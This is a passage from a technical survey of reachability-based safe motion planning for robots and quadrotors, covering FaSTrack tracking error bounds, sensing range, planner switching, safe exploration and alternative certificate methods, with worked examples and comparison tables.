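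It remains to show that the vehicle can achieve this bound. From a state (r, v) with v between −c and c, full braking against the worst opposition carries it no further right than r + (v + c)²/(2a), and no further left than r − (c − v)²/(2a). The set B contains the states for which both turning points lie within E of the planned point:

r + (v + c)²/(2a) ≤ E and r − (c − v)²/(2a) ≥ −E

When the right-hand turning point reaches E, the vehicle accelerates fully to the left. The first expression then changes at the rate ṙ − (v + c), which is never positive because ṙ cannot exceed v + c. The same argument applies on the left.

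On a plot of r against v, these two conditions define a lens-shaped region with parabolic edges. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues derived a set of this shape for the same kind of vehicle from the constant-acceleration formulas and compared it with a solution computed on a grid.

With b = 0.5 m/s, d = 0.1 m/s and a = 2 m/s², the bound is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 metres. This value of a is also the limit on vertical acceleration in the quadrotor model. The worst turn lasts 0.6 seconds and covers 0.36 metres. If the vehicle's own speed is zero, the tracking controller must take over when the error reaches 0.09 metres. At an error of 0.18 metres, the vehicle must already be heading back at 0.6 m/s.

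The bound grows roughly with the square of the planner's speed:

| Planner's top speed | Tracking error bound | Narrowest gap, excluding the vehicle's width | Time to cover 10 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 100 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.12 m | 40 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.36 m | 20 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.61 m | 1.21 m | 10 s |
| 2 m/s | 2.21 m | 4.41 m | 5 s |

Halving the planner's speed from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s thus reduces the bound to about a third.

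A disturbance that acts on the acceleration reduces the braking the vehicle can count on. If the disturbance can reach 1.5 m/s², only 0.5 m/s² of the vehicle's 2 m/s² remains, and the tracking error bound at a planner speed of 0.5 m/s rises from 0.18 to 0.72 metres. Learning a tighter disturbance bound from flight data would therefore also let the vehicle fit through narrower openings.

### When the error keeps growing

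The value function does not always converge. If the vehicle in the example had a top speed of 0.5 m/s, then each second the drift could leave it another 0.1 metres behind a point moving at the same speed. No bound on the error would hold for all time, but the error over the next 15 seconds would still be bounded.

For such cases, Chen and colleagues introduced a *time-varying* bound. The computation stops at a chosen horizon T, and W_min is now the smallest worst-case error over that horizon. After τ seconds, the vehicle has to be in the set

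B(τ) = { r : W(r, T − τ) ≤ W_min }

from which it can keep the error within W_min for the remaining T − τ seconds. As less time remains, more states meet this condition, so the set grows. The planner can use a smaller margin for the first part of its route than for the last part. The proof is the same as before, except that the largest error covers a limited period.

The bound may grow more slowly in practice than in theory. If the planned point has not moved away from the vehicle and the wind has been mild, the relative state may still lie in one of the earlier, smaller sets. The program looks for the smallest time τ for which this is true and continues from there.

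Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how to predict whether the value function will converge for a given pair of models. The engineer can often make it converge by adjusting the planning model, for instance by lowering its top speed. The time-varying version needs more memory because the controller must store a separate table for each time step.

### Three simulations

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested FaSTrack on a simulated car and two simulated quadrotors, each with a different kind of planner. The car used the *fast sweeping method*, which computes the quickest route on a grid. One quadrotor used a *rapidly-exploring random tree*, which grows a tree of possible paths from randomly chosen points, and the other used model predictive control. All three vehicles had to detect obstacles along the way.

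| | Car, 5 state variables | Quadrotor, 10 state variables | Quadrotor, 8 state variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning model | Car at a fixed speed, 3 variables | Point moving at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, 3 variables | Point accelerating at up to 1 m/s² along each axis, 4 variables |
| Largest grid | 31 × 31 × 45 × 27 × 47 | 61 × 61 × 41 × 41 | 81 × 81 × 65 × 65, stored at 75 times |
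| Computing time | About 23 hours | About 12 hours | About 30 hours |
| Memory | About 2 GB | About 300 MB | About 17 GB |
| Tracking error bound | 0.065 | About 0.9 m | 1.11 m at its smallest |
| Error in the simulation | Below 0.05 | Below 0.9 m | Below 0.45 m |

The car's grid had about 55 million points, and Chen and colleagues considered five variables the most the method could handle. The paper gives no unit for the car's bound of 0.065, which is about two thirds of the distance the planned car covers in a second. The disturbances in this run were random. An ordinary controller steered the car unless the error exceeded roughly a quarter of the bound, in which case the tracking controller took over.

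The quadrotor's equations have ten variables, too many to solve on a single grid, but they separate into a group of four for each horizontal direction and a vertical group of two. Solving the groups separately requires an error function that also splits by axis, and the resulting bound is a box around the planned point. The vertical part took only 15 seconds to solve. In the simulation, the quadrotor stayed inside the box even though the wind always blew in the worst direction.

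The bound of 0.9 metres is much larger than the 0.10 metres given by the formula for motion along a line, using the sideways acceleration of about 3.6 m/s² that this quadrotor reaches at its maximum tilt of 20°. That formula assumes that the vehicle can change its acceleration instantly, but in the quadrotor model the tilt takes most of a second to build up after a command. If the planned point reverses while the quadrotor is flying level at 0.6 m/s, the quadrotor moves about 0.76 metres relative to the point before it matches the point's velocity, compared with 0.20 metres without the delay. The point can then reverse again while the quadrotor is still tilted.

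In 2017, Herbert and colleagues computed a bound of 0.81 metres for the same model, planner speed and wind, but with tilt commands limited to 10°. The quadrotor in the later paper can tilt further, so it can do everything the more limited one can, and its true bound cannot be larger. The later paper's higher figure must therefore come from the choice of error function or from numerical approximation. If 0.81 metres is right, the later bound is more cautious than necessary, but if the later bound is exact, 0.81 metres was too small to guarantee safety.

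For the eight-variable quadrotor, the value function had not converged within a 15-second horizon, so the simulation used a time-varying bound. It covered velocity as well as position, so the planner could also respect speed limits. The quadrotor reached its goal in 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds when the planner used the largest bound throughout. The comparison used only one simulated course, so the amount of time saved may differ on others.

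Planning itself was much quicker, averaging 5 milliseconds for the random tree, 66 for the fast sweeping method and 370 for model predictive control. These planners later had to handle newly seen obstacles in real time.

The computing times reflect the processors and software available at the time. The graphics-card solver by Weekly and Bayen described earlier takes a fraction of a second for a different four-variable problem, on a grid slightly larger than the one used for the ten-variable quadrotor. Problems with five or more variables that cannot be separated remain difficult. Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the grid. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) describes one way to keep such approximations safe, because an imperfect tracking controller produces a larger error bound than the best one, which makes the obstacles larger.

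### Choosing the planning model

A bound that assumes the planned point is fleeing the vehicle is often much larger than the errors that occur. The eight-variable quadrotor's tracking error stayed below half its bound. The planner still had to enlarge obstacles by more than a metre on every side, which would have ruled out any path through a corridor two metres wide. Chen and colleagues would like to relax this worst-case assumption about the planner.

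The engineer can reduce this caution by removing motions that the planner does not need from the planning model. In the example of the line, the bound is large because the planned point can reverse at full speed. Suppose instead that the point can stop or move forward at up to 0.5 m/s, but cannot go backwards. Its velocity then stays within 0.25 m/s of a constant 0.25 m/s. The vehicle can follow it as closely as a point that moves at up to 0.25 m/s in both directions, so the bound falls from 0.18 to 0.06 metres. The planner keeps its top speed but can no longer back out of a dead end.

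One variant, PA-FaSTrack, restricts the planner to a fixed set of short manoeuvres. This makes the bound less conservative but requires every route to consist of those manoeuvres, according to *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation* (Bohn, Hess and Hohmann, 2025).

A more realistic planning model can lower the bound even more. If the planned point on the line also has limited acceleration, say 1 m/s², the vehicle can match that acceleration with 1 m/s² to spare. Only the drift then causes an error, and the bound falls to 0.1²/1 = 0.01 metres. However, the planner has to keep track of speed as well as position and allow for braking distances, which slows its search.

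This works only if the vehicle can change its acceleration as abruptly as the planned point. The eight-variable quadrotor could accelerate more than three times as hard as its planned point, but the bound on the gap was still over a metre because the point could reverse its acceleration instantly, while the quadrotor first had to change its tilt. A useful check when choosing a planning model is whether the planned point can do anything instantly that the vehicle can only do gradually.

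#### Starting from the margin

The planner's top speed is usually the easiest setting to change. Since a fast planner suits open spaces and a slow one suits narrow passages, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues computed bounds for several speeds and let the vehicle switch between them while moving. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to estimate the bound for a continuous range of speeds. This reduced a simulated car's average travel time from 37 seconds with a single speed to 22 seconds.

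Bohn and colleagues turn the problem round. An engineer often knows how much room there is and wants to know how fast the planner may go. With FaSTrack, this means guessing a speed, computing the bound and trying again. For the vehicle on a line, one can solve the formula for the speed instead:

b = √(a·E) − d

With a = 2 m/s², d = 0.1 m/s and a permitted error of 0.25 m, the planned point may move at up to 0.61 m/s.

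Bohn and colleagues do something similar for vehicles that have no such formula. They draw a circle around the vehicle with the permitted error as its radius, and ask whether the planned point can escape if it starts inside. At some places on the circle, the vehicle can only just prevent this. The method traces the motion backwards in time from those places, assuming that the point does its best to escape and the vehicle does its best to stop it. If the resulting curves meet, they and part of the circle enclose a region that the point can never leave. The method then looks for the planner speed at which this region exactly uses up the permitted error.

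In one example, a car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can turn a full circle in one second. For the car to stay within 0.25 metres of the planned point, the point can move at only about 0.10 m/s. Because the car cannot slow down, it has to circle the point as it follows. Moving the point at half the car's speed would require a much larger margin.

The method of Bohn and colleagues took 1.8 seconds of processor time to find the planner speed for a given margin and 18 seconds to find the margin for a given speed. FaSTrack on a grid with one-millimetre spacing took the equivalent of 3.6 days at a planner speed of 0.10 m/s and 13 days at 0.50 m/s. The two methods agreed at the lower speed and differed slightly at the higher one, a difference Bohn and colleagues attribute to numerical error in the grid solution. They consider this error a safety risk because a bound computed on a grid is not guaranteed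 to be large enough. They have not yet proved that the two methods always give the same bound, and their example has only two relative state variables after simplification.

#### Gusts beyond the disturbance bound

Choosing the disturbance bound involves the same compromise as before, except that a wide bound now enlarges the obstacles instead of shrinking the safe set. Gong, Li and Herbert (2024) point out in *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions* that the enlarged obstacles may block every route. On the line, allowing for a drift of 0.3 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s would raise the tracking error bound from 0.18 to 0.32 metres.

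If a gust exceeds the disturbance bound and pushes the vehicle out of B, the original controller guarantees only that the value of W will not rise further. A vehicle pushed half a metre from the plan may therefore stay that far away, which is dangerous if the planner has allowed for only 0.18 metres.

Gong and colleagues change the value function to weight errors by a factor that grows exponentially over time. If the largest weighted error is still finite, the vehicle's distance from B must shrink at least as fast as the weight grows, so the new controller brings the vehicle back to the original bound. Meanwhile, because the planned point is not a physical object, the program can move it to a place where the vehicle will not hit an obstacle on its way back.

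In simulation, a ten-variable quadrotor flew with controllers designed for still air and was suddenly displaced in ways meant to cause crashes. With the original FaSTrack, it hit an obstacle in 85 per cent of 40 runs. With the new version, it never collided but took an average of 115 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 102 for the original. When the disturbances were random instead, the original collided in fewer than 10 per cent of runs.

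Moving the planned point also saved time when there was no disturbance. In open space, the program moved the point towards the goal and the quadrotor sped up to follow it, which shortened the average journey from 96 to 81 seconds. The new guarantee holds unless a gust pushes the vehicle into a state from which a collision is already unavoidable.

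## Planning in real time through unknown surroundings

With the bound and the tracking controller computed in advance, FaSTrack repeats one short cycle in flight until the vehicle reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues describe the cycle roughly as follows:

1. Sense the surroundings and add any newly seen obstacles to the map.
2. Enlarge every obstacle by the tracking error bound. For complicated shapes, it is quicker to extend each obstacle by the largest error along each axis, which is slightly more cautious.
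3. Ask the planner for the next position of the planned point on a route around the enlarged obstacles.
4. Subtract the planned state from the vehicle's state. If the result is at the edge of the set B, use the tracking controller. Anywhere else, use any controller.
5. Apply the command for one time step, move the planned point and start again.

The planner treats space the sensor has not yet covered as free. In the car simulation, its first route ran through an obstacle that the sensor had not yet reached. The car followed that route until more of the obstacle came into view, and the planner then found a way around it. Treating unseen space as free is harmless as long as the sensor reveals every obstacle early enough.

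For the ten-variable quadrotor, finding the tracking control took 5.5 milliseconds per cycle in MATLAB on a desktop computer, and planning took another 5. The total of 10.5 milliseconds slightly exceeds the simulation's 10-millisecond time step, so a real vehicle with that computer would have to run the two in parallel or plan less often. The 2017 version by Herbert and colleagues took about 25 milliseconds per cycle but issued a command only every 100 milliseconds.

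### How far the sensor must see

Let E be the tracking error bound and Δx the furthest the planned point can move in one planning step. The vehicle may be a distance E behind the planned point. The point may then advance by Δx, and the vehicle may end up as much as E in front of it. Measured from where the vehicle is now, the space that has to be clear therefore extends to

E + Δx + E = 2E + Δx

Herbert and colleagues give a formula for the minimum sensing distance. Their quadrotor had a bound of 0.81 metres and a planner speed of 0.5 m/s, so it needed to see at least 2 × 0.81 + 0.05 = 1.67 metres. The simulated sensor reached 2 metres.

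In the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, the required sensing range is only E + Δx. That is correct if the range is measured from the planned point, but a real sensor sits on the vehicle. Their quadrotor had a tracking error bound E of 0.9 metres and detected obstacles within 1.5 metres of itself, which is less than 2E. It passed all the obstacles safely, but if it had lagged the planned point by the full 0.9 metres, it would have detected obstacles only up to 0.6 metres beyond that point, and the safety guarantee would not have applied.

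The vehicle on a line from the previous section can lose its safety guarantee if its sensor range is too short. At a planner speed of 0.5 m/s, its tracking error bound is 0.18 metres, and if planning takes 0.1 seconds, it needs a sensor range of 0.41 metres. If the range is only 0.25 metres and the vehicle lags the planned point by 0.18 metres, it sees only 0.07 metres past the point, so it may not detect a wall until the point is that close to it. Even if the point stops at once, the tracking controller guarantees only that the vehicle stays within 0.18 metres of it, and that range extends 0.11 metres past the wall's surface. The planner can back the point away, but this takes 0.22 seconds, and the vehicle has no safety guarantee until then.

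The necessary range rises steeply with the planner's speed, because both the bound and the planning step grow:

| Planner's top speed | Tracking error bound | Sensing distance if planning takes 0.1 s | Sensing distance if planning takes 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.15 m | 0.37 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.41 m | 0.86 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.61 m | 1.31 m | 2.21 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.21 m | 4.61 m | 6.41 m |

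With a 2-metre sensor, this vehicle could use the 1 m/s planner only if planning took less than about 0.8 seconds.

The formula also assumes that the planned point can stop instantly. If the point needs half a metre to stop, the sensor's range must be half a metre longer. Some planning models, such as a car at a fixed speed, cannot stop at all, so no sensing range is enough for them by itself.

### Switching between a fast and a slow planner

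*Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil et al., 2018) describes *meta-planning*, in which the program chooses a faster or slower planner for each leg of the route.

The program grows a tree of waypoints from the vehicle's position. It picks a random point and tries to connect it to the nearest waypoint with the fastest planner, which has a wide bound. If the path is blocked, it tries the next slower planner, which has a narrower bound, and it gives up on the point if every planner fails. After the tree reaches the goal, the program continues searching until its time runs out and keeps the quickest route.

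Changing to a faster planner is safe because the larger set B contains the smaller one. Changing to a slower planner is safe only if the vehicle is already inside the smaller set, which limits its speed as well as its position. The ordinary tracking controller keeps the vehicle within a set but does not bring it from a larger set into a smaller one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore solve a second Hamilton–Jacobi problem in advance. They take the smaller set as a target and work backwards in time until the states that can reach it include the whole larger set. The space these states occupy gives a *switching safety bound*, the margin the vehicle needs during the change.

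The switching bound can be wider than the fast planner's own bound. For example, a car circling a point at its tightest turn cannot move directly closer to the point. It first has to drive out of the circle and approach from further away. The quadrotor model in the paper can change its acceleration instantly, and for such a vehicle the two bounds are equal.

The tree may reach a narrow gap by a fast leg before the program finds that it needs the slow planner there. The program then replaces that leg with a slow one and checks it against the switching bound, a step the paper calls *virtual backtracking*. If the check fails, the program can drop the new waypoint or go back another leg.

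Suppose a 10-metre route consists of five 2-metre legs, and the last leg passes through a gap half a metre wide. By the earlier figures, and ignoring the vehicle's own width, the 1 m/s planner needs a gap of 1.21 metres and the 0.5 m/s planner needs 0.36 metres. The vehicle must fly the last leg at 0.5 m/s, and also the leg before it because of the changeover between planners, so the route takes 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 seconds. A 13-metre detour through open space at 1 m/s takes 13 seconds and is the better choice. If the program ignored the changeover, it would calculate 12 seconds for the route through the gap and choose that instead.

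For the six-variable quadrotor model, the advance computation took 4 minutes and 15 seconds, and planning in flight usually took well under a second. The team then flew a Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor. Motion-capture cameras measured its position about 235 times a second, and a computer sent it commands by radio 100 times a second. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles and stayed well inside the bound, even when the bound changed size at a switch. The flight was a demonstration, and the paper gives no failure rate over repeated flights.

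Gong and colleagues also included meta-planning in the simulated comparison described earlier. Its average journey without gusts was the shortest, at 77 seconds, but under the sudden displacements it collided in 88 per cent of runs, about as often as the original FaSTrack.

The proof that a meta-plan is safe relies on the planner finding a new route in time whenever an obstacle appears. If the planner can't, the planned point can stop or reverse, which works for a quadrotor that can hover but not for a fixed-wing aircraft.

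### Dead ends

A vehicle can stay clear of every known obstacle and still enter a place it cannot leave. For example, an aircraft with a minimum turning radius of 15 metres and a tracking error bound of 2 metres needs a space 34 metres wide, plus its own width, to turn around. If it enters a canyon 20 metres wide and finds the far end closed, it will crash.

In *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*, Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) prevent this by keeping the vehicle in *viable* states, from which it can reach either its starting point ("home") or the goal through space it has already seen to be free. The planner checks every path using the tracking error bound, so this holds for the real vehicle as well as for the planned point.

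The program builds two graphs, one inside the other. The larger one contains states that the vehicle can reach from home, and the smaller one contains those from which it can also get back or reach the goal. Two operations alternate:

- *Outbound expansion* picks a random state in known free space and asks an ordinary planner for a path to it from the larger graph. If there is one, the state joins the larger graph.
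- *Inbound consolidation* takes a state from the larger graph and looks for a path from it to the smaller one. If there is one, the state joins the smaller graph, together with all the states on the way to it from home.

The vehicle travels only on the smaller graph. Until the goal appears in that graph, the program sends the vehicle to an unvisited state and then back towards home. It usually picks the unvisited state closest to the goal, but sometimes picks one at random. The vehicle does not have to complete the loop, because the program can replace the plan as soon as the sensor reveals more free space.

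The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the current plan is viable. If the program does not find a better plan at the next planning step, it can keep the current one, which is still viable because space that was free is still free. By the same argument, the vehicle keeps its chance of reaching the goal, since a vehicle that can return home can still do everything it could do at the start. A planner that guaranteed only safety might leave the vehicle circling forever in a space it could not exit.

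The method is also *probabilistically complete*: it finds the goal with probability 1 if it runs for long enough and the goal is reachable by safe exploration. Random sampling eventually tries every region that the vehicle can explore with a way back, and each visit may reveal more of the surroundings. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and it excludes goals that the vehicle can reach only by taking a risk. If the canyon in the example is open at the far end but the sensor cannot see that far, the aircraft will not enter it, even if the goal lies just beyond.

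The paper tests the method in one simulation, in which a quadrotor follows the planned motion of a car moving at constant speed. The goal is straight ahead, but a narrow dead end lies just out of sensor range. The quadrotor first flies tight loops near home, then wider ones, and finally reaches the goal by a longer route. The simulation is a proof of concept and includes no hardware flights or measured comparison with other planners.

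It is harder to say how efficient such exploration should be. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) point out that when parts of the space are unknown, it is not clear what an optimal policy would be. They propose a benchmark that a planner could in principle attain, and a method that needs 0.5 to 1 second of computation per action. According to Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin, that work assumes that the vehicle can stop, which removes the worst kind of dead end.

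Another option is to update the reachable set as the map grows. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) presents a method that does this in real time and works with many kinds of planners and sensors. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation and on hardware, including with a learned planner.

### Search guided by reachability

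The indoor planner of Hu and colleagues builds on graph search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. The search ranks routes by the travel time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining, usually the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the robot's top speed.

That estimate ignores which way the robot is facing. Hu and colleagues replace it with a *time-to-reach* function Φ, the shortest time in which the robot could reach the goal in an empty room. Φ is zero at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

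min over u of ∇Φ·f(x, u) = −1

so that each second of the best driving reduces the remaining time by one second. In one example, the distance estimate is 4.20 seconds whichever way the robot faces, while Φ is 5.81 seconds facing one way and 7.89 facing the other. Because Φ ignores obstacles, it never overestimates the true time, and one table serves for every goal and every room.

A second table, specific to the room, lists the states from which the robot can no longer avoid hitting a wall or furniture. The search discards these states, whereas an ordinary planner discards only those already inside an obstacle. Each table took just under half an hour to compute and takes up more than a gigabyte.

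The baselines used the same search program but replaced one or both of these tables with the ordinary version. In simulation, each planner had 0.04 seconds per search. On the real robot, a wheeled machine 57 centimetres across, the planner ran 12 times a second in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

| Estimate of remaining time | States discarded | Simulated tasks completed | Real trips, long hallway | Real trips, dense room |
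| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Inside an obstacle | 81 of 100 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Distance | Collision unavoidable | 85 of 100 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| Time-to-reach | Inside an obstacle | 83 of 100 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Time-to-reach | Collision unavoidable | 97 of 100 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |

In the hallway, the better time estimate accounted for the whole improvement. The dense room required both tables. Without the second table, the robot drove so close to an obstacle that the planner could not find a way round it in the time allowed, and the robot stalled. The results therefore mainly reflect how often the robot got stuck, not how often it crashed. There were few real trips, and these tests did not include FaSTrack or other reachability planners.

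Discarding doomed states does not always save time. A* is a standard search method that looks for the best route without a time limit. Discarding doomed states reduced the number of states A* examined by 15 per cent but lengthened the search from 303 to 336 seconds, because the table lookups took more time than they saved. The time-to-reach estimate had a much larger effect, shortening a different set of A* searches from 414 to 21 seconds.

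The method is less suited to unknown surroundings than FaSTrack. The second table requires a map of the room, so it does not protect the robot from hitting a cupboard that someone moved after the map was made. It also assumes that no disturbance acts on the robot, although a small positive threshold can allow for some error.

### When obstacles move

FaSTrack, meta-planning and the return-path method all assume that space the sensor has seen free stays free. Without this assumption, stopping is no longer safe. Suppose a trolley rolls at 1 m/s towards a stationary planned point 1 metre away. Enlarged by a bound of 0.18 metres, the trolley reaches the point in 0.82 seconds. A planner limited to 0.5 m/s cannot outrun it and has to move the point aside. For a vehicle that relies on a return path, a closing door can break the induction, because the old plan may no longer lead home.

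Chen and colleagues note that FaSTrack can handle moving obstacles if its planner can. The tracking error bound still holds, but avoiding a collision also depends on the planner correctly predicting where the obstacles will be. Hu and colleagues instead compute a third table for encounters with people, who may walk in any direction at a fixed speed.

The assumption of perfect sensing is just as important, since a planner cannot enlarge an obstacle that the sensor has missed or put in the wrong place. The safety theorem in *SANDO* (2026), a planner for drones among unknown moving obstacles, assumes perfect tracking and an error of at most 0.3 metres in estimated positions. In flight, the estimation error was about 0.30 metres, and 0.43 for a walking person, while the tracking error measure ranged from 0.21 to 0.57 metres. In some flights the drone also continued on an old plan for up to 0.7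 seconds. It completed all twelve hardware experiments without a collision, but the paper acknowledges that its formal guarantee did not strictly hold.

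## Other ways to bound how far a vehicle can stray

The planning cycle in the last two sections needs a margin and a controller that keeps the vehicle within it, but it works the same way however the engineer obtains them. FaSTrack usually computes both on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables unless the equations separate into smaller groups. Several other methods avoid the grid, but they produce a wider margin, restrict the plans the vehicle may follow, or both.

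### Searching for a polynomial certificate

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, kept FaSTrack's pairing of a planning model with a tracking model but replaced the grid with *sum-of-squares programming*. Their program looks for a function C(r) of the relative state and a tracking controller K(r) such that

whenever C(r) = 1, dC/dt < 0 for every move the planned point can make.

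The set of states with C(r) ≤ 1 then serves as the tracking error bound. At its edge, every possible motion points inward, so a vehicle that starts inside cannot leave.

The condition covers infinitely many states. If C, K and the equations of motion are all polynomials, checking it means showing that a certain polynomial is never negative in a certain region. That is very hard in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². To prove that a polynomial is nonnegative only in a region, one can add a nonnegative multiplier times a polynomial that is never positive there, and show that the result is a sum of squares. For example, 4 − x² is negative for large x, but adding 1·(x² − 1), which is never positive where x² ≤ 1, leaves 3, so 4 − x² is positive in that region. Standard optimisation software can search for such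 squares and multipliers. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a bound that is true.

The condition contains the product of C and K, so the software cannot find the best pair in one step. It fixes C and improves K, then fixes K and improves C, and repeats. Chen and colleagues point out that the result depends on the starting guess and may be only locally optimal. The search may also fail to find any pair.

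Using polynomials can loosen the bound, as the earlier vehicle on a line shows. With a planner speed of 0.5 m/s, a drift of 0.1 m/s and an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², its exact bound is 0.18 metres. With the simplest certificate, an ellipse paired with a controller that adds fixed multiples of the error and the speed, the smallest provable bound is 0.30 metres. That controller commands 13.7 m/s² for each metre of error, less 6.7 m/s² for each metre per second of speed, so the vehicle has to lag by 0.29 metres to hold a steady 0.6 m/s. The Hamilton–Jacobi controller avoids this lag by switching abruptly between full thrust in opposite directions. Polynomials of higher degree can approximate the switch more closely, but the optimisation problem grows rapidly with the degree.

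Singh and colleagues found a similar gap for a car with five state variables following a planned car with three. Their polynomial method took 5 minutes and the grid method took about 25 hours. The polynomial bound was about 0.2 metres larger. It was either 1.7 or 2.4 times the grid's bound, because the paper's text and a figure caption give different values. The grid was the better choice for a car with four state variables, where it took 5 minutes and gave a bound of 0.1 metres, while the polynomial method took 2 minutes and gave 0.3 metres.

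The method is more useful for the third vehicle, an aeroplane with eight state variables that do not separate. The computation took under two hours. At a planned speed of 6.5 m/s, the bound was 5.6 metres forwards and backwards, 3.8 metres to each side and 4.5 metres up and down. In simulation, the aeroplane stayed within this bound while flying between trees and buildings. Neither model included wind. The program also replaced sines and cosines with polynomials that are accurate only for a limited range of angles, so the certificate had to prove that the aeroplane's angles stayed within that range.

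### Tubes around any trajectory the vehicle can fly

*Contraction theory* studies the distance between two motions of the same vehicle. If a controller makes every pair of neighbouring motions converge, the vehicle converges on any trajectory the planner chooses, so one calculation covers every trajectory. *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory* (Singh, Landry and colleagues, 2019) uses this to build a *tube*, a region of fixed cross-section around the plan that the vehicle never leaves.

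Let D be the distance between the vehicle and the plan, λ the rate at which the controller shrinks it, and w the largest disturbance. Then

rate of change of D ≤ −λ·D + α·w

where α converts the disturbance into the units of D. At D = α·w/λ the right-hand side is zero, so the distance cannot grow beyond that value. If the controller shrinks errors at a rate of 2 per second and the wind can push the vehicle away at 0.1 m/s, the radius of the tube is 0.05 metres. A vehicle that starts exactly on the plan can be at most 0.03 metres away after half a second, so a planner can use a thinner tube at first.

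D usually differs from ordinary distance. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, so its position error may grow briefly even while it is recovering. The method therefore searches in advance, again using sums of squares, for a *metric*, a formula that weights errors in position, speed and tilt so that their combination always shrinks. During flight, the controller finds the shortest path between the planned and actual states under this metric and applies the smallest correction that shortens that path fast enough.

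The planned trajectory must be one that the vehicle could follow exactly in still air. This keeps the tube narrow, because the controller has to correct only for disturbances and not for plans the vehicle can't follow. But the planner then has to compute with the full equations of motion, which is slow and which FaSTrack avoids. The plan also has to leave some thrust unused for corrections.

Singh and colleagues simulated a system with six state variables and a crosswind of up to 0.1 m/s². This wind was weak compared with the vertical disturbances Fisac allowed for with his quadrotor, which were 15 times as large. Computing each correction took about 3.5 milliseconds. The "system" adjusted its plan once a second, which took 0.35 seconds on average. Singh and colleagues left out the initial planning time because it depends on the planner. They also flew a real quadrotor through a cluttered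 laboratory.

A tube can be too wide to be useful. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) compared learned controllers on a simulated aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. One controller's tube was so wide that the planner found no route to the goal, while a controller trained to keep the position tube small left room for a route. Even the better tubes were wider than the actual tracking errors, because they allow for the worst case.

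If the model is uncertain, the engineer can add an adaptive controller, which estimates the unknown forces and cancels them. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan, 2020) combines contraction with such a controller to obtain tubes for vehicles whose model uncertainty varies with state and time.

### Libraries of verified manoeuvres

An engineer can prepare trajectories in advance to avoid planning with the full equations in flight. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) computed a finite set of manoeuvres for a small aeroplane. For each one, they used sum-of-squares programming to find a controller and a *funnel*, a region around the manoeuvre that the aeroplane stays inside despite bounded disturbances and errors in the model.

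During flight, the planner joins funnels end to end so that none of them touches an obstacle. Every state in which one manoeuvre can end must be a valid starting state for the next. If a turn can finish as much as 0.3 metres off course but the next manoeuvre must start no more than 0.2 metres off course, the planner cannot join them.

The funnels also help the planner choose between manoeuvres. A sharp roll may keep the aeroplane farther from the trees than straight flight does, but gusts disturb it more during a roll. A planner that compared only the intended paths would choose the roll. Comparing the funnels may show that flying straight is safer, or that neither manoeuvre is safe and the vehicle should abandon its mission.

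Majumdar and Tedrake tested the method on a fixed-wing aeroplane that avoided obstacles at about 5 m/s in a room with motion-capture cameras. The method's main weakness is its fixed set of trajectories, as *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) notes. Adding manoeuvres makes it more likely that some combination fits through a narrow gap, but the engineer has to compute and verify a funnel for each one.

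### Discarding unsafe trajectories before choosing one

*Reachability-based trajectory design* replaces the finite library with a continuous family of short trajectories, each described by a few numerical parameters. The engineer computes in advance a forward reachable set, which gives the places the robot could be for every parameter value, allowing for tracking error. When the robot detects an obstacle, the program uses this set to find the parameters that could lead to a collision, discards them and picks the best of the rest.

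A robot drives at k m/s for one second, then brakes evenly to a stop over the next two, travelling 2k metres in total. If a wall is 5 metres ahead, the tracking error is at most 0.1 metres and the robot's body extends 0.27 metres from its centre, every speed above 2.3 m/s is unsafe.

Each trajectory ends with this braking phase in case the robot finds no other safe one. The robot follows only the first part of its plan while it computes the next. If it finds no safe parameter in time, it finishes the old plan, which it has already checked against the obstacles, and comes to rest. At 2.3 m/s, the robot in the example would stop with its front at least 3 centimetres from the wall. A robot that starts at rest in a safe place therefore always has a safe plan, as long as the obstacles stay still and the sensor detects them early enough. A vehicle that cannot stop must end its plans in some other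 safe way, such as circling in free space.

#### The quadrotor version

Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan (2019), in *Technical Report*, extended the method from ground robots to a quadrotor. Earlier versions had computed the reachable set with sums of squares, in at most five dimensions. The quadrotor's set had 13, so they used the *zonotopes* mentioned earlier. A zonotope consists of all the points

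c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ, with every β between −1 and 1

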